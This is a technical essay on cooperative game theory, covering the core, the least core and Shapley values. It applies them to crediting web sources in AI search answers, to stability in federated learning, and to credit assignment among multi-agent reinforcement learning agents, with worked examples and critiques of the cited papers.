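A publisher can block an AI company's web crawlers, and a hospital can stop contributing to a joint model. The argument that underpaid groups will leave should apply to these cases if it applies anywhere in machine learning.

### An answer drawn from several pages

A chatbot may answer a question by searching the web and combining information from several pages. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, by Harris, Prasad and Trockman, treats the creators of those pages as players who share a reward of 1. The value $v(S)$ is the reward the answer would have earned if the language model had read only the pages in $S$. In the simplest version, $v(S)$ is 1 if those pages are enough to answer the question correctly and 0 otherwise. The same approach covers a generated video that shows several people's likenesses, where $v(S)$ could be the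 advertising revenue from a video of only the people in $S$.

Suppose one page contains the complete answer, and four others each contain a quarter of it. The complete page alone could earn the whole reward, and so could the four partial pages together. One side must receive 1/2 or less, so the core is empty and some group has a deficit of at least 1/2. The egalitarian least core gives 1/2 to the complete page and 1/8 to each partial page. If $k$ groups with no pages in common could each answer the question, the largest deficit is at least $1-1/k$.

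### How grading errors change the deficit

The platform observes only the reward for the answer it gave, so it has to estimate the other values, for example by asking a language model to answer from fewer pages and then to grade the result. Harris and colleagues proved a bound on how much errors in these estimates can change the least-core deficit.

The proof uses a lottery that picks one group and gives every player the same chance $\mu$ of being in it. Since the shares add up to 1, the chosen group receives $\mu$ on average under any allocation. Its average deficit is therefore its average value minus $\mu$, and at least one group has a deficit at least that large. In Game B, a lottery that picks each pair with probability 1/3 has an average value of 76.7 and an average share of 66.7, so some pair receives at least 10 less than its value. The least-core deficit of Game B is exactly 10.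 By linear programming duality, every game has a lottery that gives its exact least-core deficit.

Replacing the true values $v$ with estimates $\hat v$ changes a lottery's average value by at most its average error. If $\varepsilon^*$ and $\hat\varepsilon$ are the true and estimated least-core deficits, then

$$|\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon^*|\le\max_{\lambda}\sum_S\lambda_S\,|\hat v(S)-v(S)|$$

where $\lambda_S$ is the probability of picking $S$ and the maximum covers all lotteries that include every player equally often. It also follows that if no estimate is wrong by more than $\delta$, the estimated least-core shares leave no group with a true deficit above $\varepsilon^*+2\delta$.

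This is reassuring when values vary smoothly, but with all-or-nothing values every mistake is an error of 1. Suppose 32 pages form two halves, A and B, and answering the question requires all 16 pages in A. Giving A the whole reward is stable. Now suppose the grader also accepts answers from any group that contains all of B. It is wrong about only one group in 65,000, yet the deficit jumps from 0 to 1/2, and B receives half the reward though it contributes nothing. The same jump would occur if the grader were wrong only about the group made up of exactly the pages in B, which is one group out of four billion. With more pages, the proportion of errors shrinks exponentially while the jump stays the same.

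The theorem's limit, 0.94 in the example, allows for this jump but is not a close estimate of it. In practice, a low overall error rate is little evidence that the shares are accurate. A platform would do better to recheck the small groups that seem able to answer the question without the others.

### Looking for underpaid creators

A minimal winning coalition is a group that can answer the question but couldn't if it lost any one of its members. The two in the example above are the complete page alone and the four partial pages together. If extra pages never spoil an answer, only these minimal groups need to be checked. Any larger group that can answer contains one of them, has the same value of 1 and receives at least as much, so satisfying the minimal groups satisfies all the others. There can still be many minimal groups, such as 252 when any five of ten pages are enough.

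Harris and colleagues showed that if the platform starts with all but $\eta$ of these groups, constraint generation finds the rest in $\eta+1$ searches, provided that each search returns the lowest-paid group that can answer. No fast method guarantees this in general, but a language model can read the pages and suggest likely groups. It first suggests groups that look sufficient, then after each round uses the current shares to suggest groups that may be underpaid. The platform tests every suggestion, so a bad one only wastes calls to the model. But a group that is never suggested may stay underpaid.

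The assumption that extra pages do no harm can also fail, because a page with a misleading detail may distract the model.

### Tests with 10 and 32 pages

Harris and colleagues tested these methods on 32 questions from each of two collections. The first, BrowseComp-Plus, contains hard web-search questions and pages that people labeled as having the complete answer, having partial evidence, or being irrelevant. These labels were unreliable, because only 64% of the pages labeled complete led to a correct answer on their own. So the researchers generated a second collection, in which either one page or a combination of two to ten others answers each question.

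Testing a group took two calls to a language model, one to answer and one to grade. These are the results for 32 pages:

| Method | Calls per question | Deficit, BrowseComp-Plus | Deficit, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Procaccia's random sampling | 8,192 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Constraint generation with random tests | About 2,200 on BrowseComp-Plus | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Constraint generation with a language model's suggestions | 64 to 145 | 0.51 to 0.80 across versions | 0.51 to 0.80 across versions |

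Ten pages were few enough to check every group. When the language model suggested both the starting groups and the later ones, the deficit came within 0.01 of the best result for more than 90% of questions, after fewer than 100 calls. Asking the model to name the shares without any testing was often nearly as good as random sampling, but on one question it left a deficit of 0.90, compared with 0.67 for random sampling.

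The savings in calls are clear, but the deficits for 32 pages are harder to interpret. Each is the level that only 1% of 4,096 random groups exceeded. Harris and colleagues ignored the top 1% because a single grading error can produce a deficit of 1. About 99% of random groups contain at least ten of the 32 pages, so even an equal split would have a deficit of at most about 0.7 by this measure. A page that could answer alone would almost never be sampled by itself, so its deficit could be much larger than the table shows.

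Random sampling also gave credit to 72% of the irrelevant pages. A random group that answers correctly usually includes several irrelevant pages, and paying any page in the group helps satisfy that group's inequality. The language model suggested groups of useful pages, which reduced that share to 2% or less, but up to 47% of the pages with a complete answer then received nothing.

### Whether a deficit of one half drives creators away

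More computation wouldn't remove these deficits. In the generated collection, either a single page or a separate combination of pages can answer each question on its own, so the largest deficit is at least 1/2 under any division. Some questions with ten pages had deficits of 0.5, 0.67 and 0.75, which match $1-1/k$ for $k = 2$, 3 and 4 interchangeable sources.

The deficit measures how much the pages duplicate one another and is weak evidence of whether their creators will leave. The user needs only one answer, so the sources cannot each earn the full reward elsewhere. If they could, a deficit of this size would break up the arrangement. In the first example, if the creator of the complete page blocks the crawler, the platform can use the four partial pages and loses nothing. The platform loses only if the creators of the complete page and at least one partial page both withdraw.

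Treating the platform as a player makes the problem worse for creators. No answer earns anything without the platform, so it has a veto, while none of the five pages does. The core then gives the platform everything, like the owner of the only left glove. Applying the least core among creators makes sense only once the platform has set aside a fund for them. The least core can divide that fund evenhandedly among groups of creators, but it gives no basis for setting the fund's size or predicting who will stay. Whether creators stay depends on what other buyers would pay and on total income over many answers, rather than the reward for one.

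### Shapley payments for AI search

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, proposed paying sources by a Shapley value that is quick to compute. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. If $s_{ij}$ is source $i$'s score for point $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that point, the value of a group is

$$v(S)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in S}s_{ij}$$

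so each point counts only through its best source. Suppose three sources support one point with scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. All three share the first 0.2 equally, the two stronger sources share the next 0.4, and the strongest receives the last 0.4. Their Shapley values are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.67. The least core gives them 0, 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the largest deficit only from 0.33 to 0.30.

This game has diminishing returns, so its core is empty whenever two sources support the same point. A publisher could also raise its total Shapley value by posting the same article on several sites, according to earlier results on copying.

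The choice of $v$ can matter more than the choice between the Shapley value and the least core. For the complete page and the four partial pages, with each quarter of the answer as one key point, the shares are:

| Rule | Complete page | Each partial page |
|---|---|---|
| Least core, with either definition of $v$ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Shapley value, all-or-nothing $v$ | 4/5 | 1/20 |
| MaxShapley | 1/2 | 1/8 |

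With all-or-nothing values, a partial page adds value only if it completes the set before the complete page arrives. MaxShapley gives credit for each quarter, and its shares here equal the least core's.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 295 questions with six possible sources each. On one of the three question sets, its top-ranked sources overlapped with those people had marked as relevant by 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used 5.4% of the text processing needed to compute the exact Shapley value of whole-answer grades. The tests compared rankings with relevance labels and didn't measure whether groups of publishers received their value.

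They also found that grading whole answers can be erratic. Two answers that meant the same to human readers received average scores of 0.3 and 1. MaxShapley avoids grading a new answer for every group, while the tests by Harris and colleagues depended on such grades.

### How AI companies pay publishers

No platform or data market appears to pay contributors by the core or the Shapley value. The start-up ProRata, which runs the AI search engine Gist, uses a simpler rule. It says it keeps half of the advertising revenue and shares the other half proportionally among the publishers whose content was used in the answer. Its founder told Caltech's alumni website that each partner's monthly payment reflects how often answers used its content and how much of those answers it supplied. Tobitt (2025), in *Prorata*, reported that the company had signed almost 100 publisher agreements. If publishers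 supply separate parts of an answer and each part has its own value, proportional shares agree with both the core and the Shapley value. If two publishers supply the same fact, the company needs another rule to split the credit.

Other payments depend on negotiation or use. The largest publishing groups get most of the direct deals, which can pay up to \$50 million a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from \$0.001 a page*. This is to be expected if pay depends on whether a publisher's withdrawal would hurt the AI company. Google has introduced what Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, call a pay-per-value scheme. How to measure that value is an open question, according to Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*.

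### Training a model together

In federated learning, several parties train a model without sharing their raw data. For example, hospitals can each train a model on their own patients' data and send only the parameters to a server, which averages them. Often nobody is paid. Each hospital's reward is a more accurate model, and it can't transfer that accuracy to another hospital. So, as in Aumann's version of the core, a group will leave only if every member would do better.

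Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, calculated when parties would stay together. In their simplest case, each party wants to estimate an average for its own population, such as the effect of a treatment. If $M$ parties with $n$ samples each use one shared estimate, each party's expected squared error is

$$\frac{\mu_e}{Mn}+\sigma^2\,\frac{M-1}{M}$$

where $\mu_e$ measures the noise in the samples and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true averages differ between parties. Adding parties reduces the first term because there is more data, but increases the second because the other populations are different. Joining therefore helps if $n$ is below $\mu_e/\sigma^2$. The table shows the errors of parties a, b and c when this threshold is 10 samples:

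| Samples held by a, b and c | All separate | a and b together | All together | Stable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | All together |
| 5, 5, 25 | 2, 2, 0.4 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.4 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 | a and b together |
| 25, 25, 25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | All separate |

In the second row, c would most like to work with only one of the others, which would reduce its error to 0.39. But a and b prefer each other. Payments to c wouldn't help if all errors count equally, because the three errors add up to 3.4 when c works alone and 3.51 when all three work together.

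Donahue and Kleinberg proved that the grand coalition is stable if parties come in only two sizes, both at or below the threshold. Their follow-up, *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021), extended this to parties of any size below the threshold. When there are two sizes, one below the threshold and one above, there is always an arrangement in which no party can gain by moving alone to a group that would accept it, but several parties might still gain by leaving together. The first paper left open whether a core-stable arrangement exists for every combination of sizes.

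Personalised models make cooperation easier. If each party mixes the shared model with its own in the best proportion, no party gains by leaving on its own, although a group still might. In one example, three parties with 30 samples each have an error of 0.280 when they work with a party that has 300 samples, and 0.278 when only the three work together. If each party can choose a separate weight for every other party's model, the grand coalition is always stable, because a party can give an unhelpful model a weight of zero. This assumes that the parties know enough about the noise and their differences to choose the best weights.

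### One model for everyone

Sometimes all the parties have to use the same model. Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, define a party's utility $u_i(\theta)$ as a constant $M_i$ minus model $\theta$'s average error on that party's data. They call $\theta$ core-stable if no group $S$ and other model $\theta'$ satisfy

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(\theta')\ge u_i(\theta)\ \text{ for every member of } S$$

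with a strict inequality for at least one member. A quarter of the parties can therefore object only if another model would make each of them about four times as well off. Without the factor $|S|/n$, a party could object to any model except its own favourite.

This differs from dividing money. It also differs from leaving, because the alternative $\theta'$ can be any model, even one that the group couldn't train with its own data. The definition gives each group influence in proportion to its size, so a single party among ten may receive only a tenth of its best possible utility, which is little reason to stay. The result also depends on $M_i$, which only has to exceed the largest possible error. If errors range from 0 to 1 and $M_i$ is 10 for everyone, all utilities lie between 9 and 10, and no group with fewer than 90% of the parties can object to any model.

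The proportional veto core, a related idea, avoids this problem by using only the parties' rankings of the models. As *Policy Aggregation* (2024) describes it, any given percentage of the parties can veto the same percentage of the options. The paper also notes that other researchers have extended the idea to federated learning.

When errors are convex functions of the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, the model $\theta^*$ that maximises the product of the utilities is core-stable. For any other model $\theta'$, the ratios $u_i(\theta')/u_i(\theta^*)$ add up to at most $n$. If a group $S$ could object to $\theta^*$ in favour of $\theta'$, each member's ratio would be at least $n/|S|$ and at least one would be higher, so the total would exceed $n$. For neural networks, Chaudhury and colleagues proved only an approximate guarantee against models with similar parameters.

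Their training method, CoreFed, gives more weight to updates from parties with low utility. They compared it with FedAvg, the standard averaging method, on image and income data. In one test, the three parties' utilities were 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46 with FedAvg and 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32 with CoreFed. The FedAvg model wasn't core-stable because the first party could object alone, since a third of its CoreFed utility of 1.63 is more than 0.25. The tests don't show that CoreFed's models are core-stable, because they compare each model with only one alternative.

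### Trading data and dividing profits

Parties can also keep separate models and let one another train on some of their data. Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, measure each party's gain as its benefit minus its cost of sharing. They prove that a stable exchange always exists if benefits grow at a steady or slowing rate as a party receives more data, and costs grow at a steady or rising rate as it shares more. The proof averages the exchanges that different groups could make, much like the argument for markets, and then applies Scarf's theorem.

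Without these conditions, three parties may have no stable exchange. In one example, data is useful to a party only if it receives almost all of another's data set, and sharing with two others causes a party an extremely large loss. Any two parties gain by trading, but one of them can then do better by trading with the third. If the three share data in a circle instead, one party loses and withdraws.

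Finding a stable exchange is PPAD-hard even when one is guaranteed to exist, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. In simulations, however, the number of search steps grew only in proportion to the number of parties.

If a federation earns a profit, the parties can divide it as in an ordinary cooperative game. *Efficient Core-selecting Incentive Mechanism for Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2023) adapts core-selecting auctions to this setting and notes that the core may be empty. *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends the least core to keep parties from leaving. It tests the method on a model for detecting heart disease, with profit proportional to recall, the share of patients with the disease whom the model identifies.

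| | Demographics unit | General clinic | Cardiology department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Least core | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Shapley value | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Ni and colleagues prefer the least core partly because it gives more to the specialists. But each party receives 0.36 less than it could earn alone. Together the three earn only 0.86, but they would earn a total of 1.93 if they could all sell separate models, so on these figures they would do better to leave. The figures also measure recall, which is a poor guide to profit because a model that labels every patient as ill has a perfect recall of 1.

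## Credit for agents trained as a team

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error from one shared reward, such as a win in a team game. Each agent's policy sets the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts these probabilities. Unlike publishers or hospitals, the agents can't withdraw, so their credit matters only for how it affects what they learn.

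### How a shared reward misleads

Many algorithms train on the advantage, which is how much better an outcome is than what the team usually gets from the same situation. *CORA* (Ji, Xu and Wang, 2025) describes a case in which two agents try new actions at the same moment and the advantage is −5. It would also have been −5 if only agent 2 had tried its new action, but +5 if only agent 1 had. Giving both agents −5 makes both new actions less likely, even though agent 1's is part of the best combination.

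This mistake tends to cancel out over time. On other occasions agent 1 tries the action while agent 2 behaves as usual, and both receive +5. After enough attempts, the average signal for an action equals its average effect on the team, given how the other agents currently behave. But in a large team the others' choices add so much noise that this can take a very long time.

Collecting more data doesn't solve another problem, relative overgeneralisation. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both try a new action, lose 5 if only one does, and earn 0 if neither does. If each tries it 10% of the time, the team averages 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 when a given agent tries it and −0.5 when that agent doesn't. Both agents therefore learn to avoid the action, although trying it together would be best. Trying it has the higher average only if the partner tries it more than a quarter of the time.

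### Difference rewards and COMA

Difference rewards, the leave-one-out credit that Agogino and Tumer call the difference utility, reduce this noise by subtracting what the team would have earned if the agent had taken a fixed default action. Garrido-Merchán proves that this subtraction doesn't change the equilibria, the joint actions that no agent could improve by switching alone. Two agents who both avoid the new action are in such an equilibrium, because either would lose the team 5 by trying it alone. Difference rewards therefore don't solve relative overgeneralisation.

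COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, needs no default action. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *SHAQ*, write its credit for agent $i$ as

$$x_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s)\,Q\bigl(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\bigr)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward the team can expect if it takes the joint action $a$ in situation $s$. A neural network called a critic estimates it. The sum averages $Q$ over the actions agent $i$ might have taken, weighted by its policy $\pi_i$, while the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ stay fixed. The formula therefore represents an agent's "absence" by replacing its actual action with its usual mix of actions.

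In the example with two new actions, agent 1 receives −5 − (−5) = 0 and agent 2 receives −5 − 5 = −10. COMA no longer discourages agent 1's promising action. The credits add up to −10 instead of −5, but this does not harm training.

### Shapley credit

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) replaced this single comparison with an average over joining orders. For each agent, its algorithm, SQDDPG, randomly draws a group of other agents to treat as having already joined. A critic takes as input the actions of the group and the agent, with everyone else's actions set to zero, and estimates how much the agent adds. The agent's credit is the average of these estimates over several groups.

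SQDDPG was tested on a traffic simulation in which cars must cross junctions without colliding. The table shows how often there was no collision. MADDPG is an older method that trains every agent to predict the shared reward.

| Version of the task | COMA | MADDPG | SQDDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Medium | 82.5% | 87.9% | 89.0% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 84.2% | 87.0% |

In another task, three predators chased one prey. The correlation between a predator's credit and the inverse of its distance from the prey was 0.32 for SQDDPG, 0.13 for COMA and at most 0.05 for the other methods. Wang and colleagues take this result as evidence of fair credit, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in credit. Distance is also only a rough measure of contribution, because the reward depends only on the closest predator.

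Training adjusts the critics until the credits add up to the expected team reward. It does not require an agent's estimated contribution to equal the difference between two groups' values, and many other divisions would therefore fit the data equally well. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) discusses the limits of estimating contributions directly and proposes another algorithm, SMFPPO, to address them.

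### SHAQ and the Markov core

The same four researchers later designed SHAQ to reach what they call the Markov core. In every situation $s$, each group must receive at least as much as it could earn from then on:

$$x(S;s)\ge\max_{\pi_S}V^{\pi_S}(s)\quad\text{for every group } S \text{ and situation } s$$

$V^{\pi_S}(s)$ is the total reward group $S$ would collect by following the policies $\pi_S$, with later rewards counting for less. No group would then gain by leaving at any point during the task.

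SHAQ learns a score $Q_i$ for each agent's actions and adjusts the scores to make the two sides of this equation match:

$$\sum_i\delta_i\,Q_i(s,a_i)\;=\;R+\gamma\sum_i\max_{a_i'}Q_i(s',a_i')$$

$R$ is the team's reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The factor $\delta_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ takes its highest-scoring action, and otherwise SHAQ learns the value of $\delta_i$. If every $\delta_i$ were always 1, SHAQ would be the same as an older method, VDN (value-decomposition networks).

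Wang and colleagues tested SHAQ on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where each agent controls one unit in a battle. SHAQ had the highest win rate in five of the six hard and very hard battles whose results they highlight. The credits also looked sensible. In one battle, an agent that faced away from the enemy received a credit of only 0.84.

However, the theory behind SHAQ gives all agents the same credit when they all act optimally. Wang and colleagues call this extremely fair, but it isn't the Shapley value unless the agents contribute equally. In Game A, equal credit would give each player 33.3, while their Shapley values are 45, 30 and 25. An equal split may also fall outside the core, as it does in the glove game. Their formula includes a correction $b_i$ for agents that contribute nothing, but it requires every $b_i$ to be at least 0 and a sum of positive multiples of them to equal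 0, so every $b_i$ must be 0.

### Testing the assumption of convexity

Both papers rely on the theorem that the Shapley value of a convex game is in the core. But they define a convex game as one in which separate groups never lose by merging, which is a much weaker condition than the theorem requires. Game B meets this weaker condition, because no single player earns anything and the three together earn more than any pair. Yet its core is empty, and its Shapley value gives players 1 and 2 together 16.7 less than they could earn as a pair.

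Game B becomes a learning task if three agents play a single round for those rewards, so it is also a counterexample to the claim about the Markov core. The glove game and the majority game also meet the weaker condition and are counterexamples for the same reason. The claim would be correct for games that are convex in the usual sense, where each agent's contribution never falls as its group grows.

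The researchers' own test tasks can fail this stronger condition. In SHAQ's chase task, catching a prey takes two predators acting together and earns 10. If three predators surround the last prey, any two of them can earn 10 and the third adds nothing, so they are playing the majority game. In the 2019 chase task, two predators next to the prey could each catch it alone, but together they can still catch it only once, so even the weaker condition fails.

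Despite these problems, SHAQ's win rates are evidence for its training method, but they don't test whether the core contributed to them. The algorithm learns only from the team's reward and never observes what a smaller group could earn, so it can't check whether its credits are in the core.

### How CORA uses the core

CORA (coalitional rational advantage decomposition) does estimate a value for each group and applies the core inequalities to these values. Suppose the agents have just taken the joint action $a$ in situation $s$. The value of group $S$ is how much better than usual the team would have done if only the members of $S$ had taken these actions:

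$$v(S)=\mathbb E_{a'_{-S}\sim\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a_S,a'_{-S})\bigr]-V(s)$$

The expectation averages over the other agents' possible actions under their current policies, and $V(s)$ is the team's expected reward when all agents follow their policies. The empty group therefore has value 0, and $v(N)$ is the ordinary team advantage. In the 2025 version, agents outside the group instead took a baseline action, such as their most likely one.

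CORA then finds credits by solving

$$\text{minimise } \varepsilon+\lambda\sum_i\left(x_i-\frac{v(N)}{n}\right)^2$$

$$\text{subject to } x(N)=v(N),\quad x(S)\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every group } S,\quad \varepsilon\ge0$$

Without the squared term, this would be the least-core program. If three agents gain 9 only when they all try something new, that program could return (9, 0, 0), which leaves two of them with no credit to learn from. The squared term favours equal credits and gives each agent 3.

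In the two-agent case, the values are $v(\{1\})=5$, $v(\{2\})=-5$ and $v(N)=-5$. Agent 1 must receive at least $5-\varepsilon$ and agent 2 at least $-5-\varepsilon$. These minimums add up to $-2\varepsilon$, which can't exceed $-5$, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $2.5$. When $\varepsilon=2.5$, the only possible credits are $2.5$ for agent 1 and $-7.5$ for agent 2. With these credits, training makes agent 1's action more likely. It also discourages agent 2's action more strongly than the shared signal did.

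The weight $\lambda$ has to be small for this to work. Ji and colleagues use 0.01, which gives exactly these credits. The appendix to the 2025 version prints the program without a weight, which is the same as setting $\lambda$ to 1 and gives −2.25 and −2.75, almost an equal split. The scale of the values also matters, because the penalty is squared. If every value in the example were ten times as large and $\lambda$ stayed at 0.01, agent 1 would receive 0 instead of 25. An implementation therefore needs to keep advantages on a consistent scale.

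### Comparing the rules with three agents

With two agents, the Shapley value is also (2.5, −7.5), so this example can't show what the core adds, but one with three agents can. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can gain 12 by lifting a crate together. If either tries alone, the crate falls and the task ends with a loss of 12. Agent 3 can wander into their path, which loses the team 6 if nobody is lifting and makes any lift fail. All three try these actions at once, and the team loses 12.

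| Rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Leave-one-out credit | 0 | 0 | −24 |
| Shapley value | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| CORA | 1.5 | 1.5 | −15 |

Only CORA encourages agents 1 and 2 to try lifting again. The Shapley value includes the joint lift in their favour, but it also includes the failures when either lifts alone, and these slightly outweigh the joint lift. Encouraging the agents to lift is risky because an agent that becomes more willing to lift may also lift alone. It helps only if both agents become more willing at about the same time.

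### What the inequalities guarantee

Ji and colleagues prove bounds on policy improvement for groups of agents. The connection with the core is easiest to see in an idealised update that multiplies the odds of each agent's new action, compared with any alternative, by $e^{\eta x_i}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Take a group $S$ and compare its new joint action with one in which every member does something else. Because the agents choose independently, the odds of the new joint action are multiplied by

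$$\prod_{i\in S}e^{\eta x_i}=e^{\eta x(S)}\ge e^{\eta(v(S)-\varepsilon)}$$

If $v(S)$ is greater than $\varepsilon$, the group's joint action must become more likely relative to that alternative. In the two-agent case with a step size of 0.1, the odds of agent 1's action rise by 28% under CORA and fall by 39% under the shared signal.

The guarantee is weak when $\varepsilon$ is large. Suppose agent 1's new action would gain 2 on its own, agent 2's new action would change nothing on its own, and both actions together would lose 5. The lowest possible $\varepsilon$ is then 3.5, and agent 1 receives −1.5, so training still discourages an action that would help on its own.

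The 2025 version also includes a theorem that CORA's credits encourage actions with a higher expected team reward. The proof uses only the fact that the credits add up to the team's advantage, so the theorem would hold for any division of that advantage, even one that gives all of it to a single agent.

### CORA's results

Ji and colleagues added CORA to PPO, a standard training method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. They compared it mainly with MAPPO, which uses PPO with a shared advantage, and HAPPO, which updates the agents one after another.

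| Benchmark | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward tables | One ordinary table and three with 5, 10 or 15 separate peaks | CORA learned faster and earned more |
| Hilly reward surface | Two agents each choose one coordinate | CORA reached the best overall performance |
| VMAS, simulated robots | Giving way in a corridor with two or four agents; navigation | CORA earned more and was more stable |
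| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, agents that control parts of one robot | Five robot tasks | CORA was best in four; HAPPO was slightly better in one |
| StarCraft | Five battles | CORA won more often in all five |
| Google Research Football | Three attacking situations | CORA earned more in all three |

Random reward tables with several peaks are a good test of relative overgeneralisation. Nearly every joint action away from a peak loses reward, so agents that settle on a low peak have to change their actions together to reach a higher one.

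CORA's computational load comes from its critic, which has to estimate a value for each group of agents at every step. Besides the empty and grand coalitions, five agents form 30 groups and ten form 1,022. Ji and colleagues therefore sample groups at random, with a guarantee that, like Yan and Procaccia's, holds for most groups. In a five-agent task, using more groups generally improved performance, especially early in training, but 10 or 15 groups still gave competitive results.

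They also solved the program for seven agents with randomly generated values. When they sampled fewer groups, the credits violated slightly more inequalities, but the solution stayed close to the full solution and took much less time to compute. This experiment tests the calculation but not learning in large teams, where rare but important groups are harder to find.

The term that favours equal credits often helped too. On the hilly surface, agents trained without it followed more scattered paths.

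### Small coalitions and the nucleolus

A large team may do better by splitting up. In a battle, for example, some units can draw enemy fire while others attack. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides a task into subtasks, such as destroying one enemy unit, and treats the agents working on each subtask as a coalition. One network estimates what each coalition could earn, and others learn the agents' individual scores.

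At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the largest deficit and adds a multiple of this deficit to the training target. This raises the agents' scores when a group seems to receive too little credit, but the scores no longer have to add up to the expected team reward. The theory defines credit by the nucleolus, which compares all the deficits in order from largest to smallest. The training uses only the largest deficit, so in practice the algorithm is closer to the least core.

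The table gives approximate final win rates in StarCraft. QMIX and OW-QMIX extend VDN by combining the agents' scores in more flexible ways.

| Battle | Nucleolus method | VDN | QMIX | OW-QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | Nearly 100% | 85% | 80% | Nearly 100% | 45% |
| 2c vs 64zg | Nearly 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3s vs 5z | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | At most 60% |
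| 5m vs 6m | Nearly 100% | Below 40% | Nearly 100% | Below 40% | 70% |
| 8m vs 9m | Nearly 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Corridor | Over 90% | Nearly 80% | At most 20% | At most 20% | At most 20% |

The largest gains came in the last two battles, where the agents were outnumbered. In a chase task with eight predators and four prey, the method learned quickly, but QMIX had the best final performance.

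SHAQ's results show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. In the battle 3s vs 5z, it beat every other method, including VDN and QMIX, in its designers' tests, but came last in this table.

Li and colleagues also illustrate the coalitions that appeared in three battles. In 3s vs 5z, for example, one unit drew all the enemy's fire while two others attacked. This is a sensible tactic, but any team that splits its attacks will form coalitions under their definition. They don't compare these coalitions with those the other methods formed or test their own method without the deficit term, so it's unclear whether the nucleolus caused them.

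### Agents that cannot defect

One objection to these methods is that the economic argument for the core doesn't apply to agents that can't leave. Garrido-Merchán says that when one party owns all the agents, the core is "a diagnostic rather than a constraint". He prefers the Shapley value as a learning signal because it always exists and small changes in the coalitions' values can't change it abruptly.

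CORA's values also differ from what a group could earn by leaving the team. When group $S$ tries its new actions, the outsiders keep working, and $v(S)$ counts the whole team's reward, including what the outsiders produce. A group that left couldn't take the outsiders' contribution with it. Under the earlier distinction between exact correspondences and analogies, CORA's use of the core is an analogy, because it applies the core's form to a different purpose.

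The best reply is that CORA's inequalities serve a purpose even if no agent can leave the team. They limit how strongly training can discourage a promising joint action because of another agent's mistake. In the crate example, agents 1 and 2 need credit because the team would benefit if they lifted again, whether or not they could form a team of their own. This is a good reason to consider the rule, but the rule has to be judged by how well the agents learn.

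### Protection, less noise or more exploration

CORA's better results could have other causes, such as credits that are less noisy or that keep agents exploring for longer. The average credit for each action helps distinguish these explanations, because a method that only reduces noise leaves the average unchanged.

Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value give each of an agent's actions the same average credit as the shared signal does, provided that agents outside a group follow their current policies. With agent $i$'s action fixed, averaging over the others' actions gives a value of $v(\{i\})$ for any group that contains $i$ and 0 for any group that doesn't. Every marginal contribution of $i$ therefore averages to $v(\{i\})$, just as the shared signal does.

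CORA can change the average, but it doesn't always. In the earlier game, where two agents earn 10 together and lose 5 if only one tries the new action, the shared signal for that action averages −2.7 after subtracting the team's usual reward, and so does CORA's credit. With exact values, CORA therefore wouldn't help overcome relative overgeneralisation in this game.

In another game, two agents each choose left or right with equal probability. The team gains 3 if agent 1 goes left and loses 3 if it goes right. It also gains 1 if the agents match and loses 1 if they don't. Agent 2's choice makes no difference on average, so the other rules give it an average credit of 0 for either choice. CORA gives it 0.25 for left and −0.25 for right. This steers agent 2 towards left, which will be the better choice once agent 1 has learned to go left, so CORA does more than reduce noise here. But the effect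 comes entirely from the term that favours equal credits, since the Shapley value satisfies the core inequalities equally well in this game.

The same is true whenever agents affect one another only in pairs. Their values then form a network game like those described earlier, plus a separate amount for each agent. The Shapley value equals the nucleolus in such games, so it keeps the largest deficit as low as possible. One version of CORA uses a critic that allows only these pairwise effects. For that critic, the Shapley value would be each agent's own effect plus half of each effect it shares with another agent, and it could be computed without sampling groups or solving a program.

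The published experiments don't show which explanation is right. Ji and colleagues don't compare CORA with COMA or a Shapley method, and their baselines don't use group values. CORA may have outperformed those baselines because it gets more information from its critic. The improvement from sampling more groups is ambiguous in the same way, since each group adds both an inequality and another estimate.

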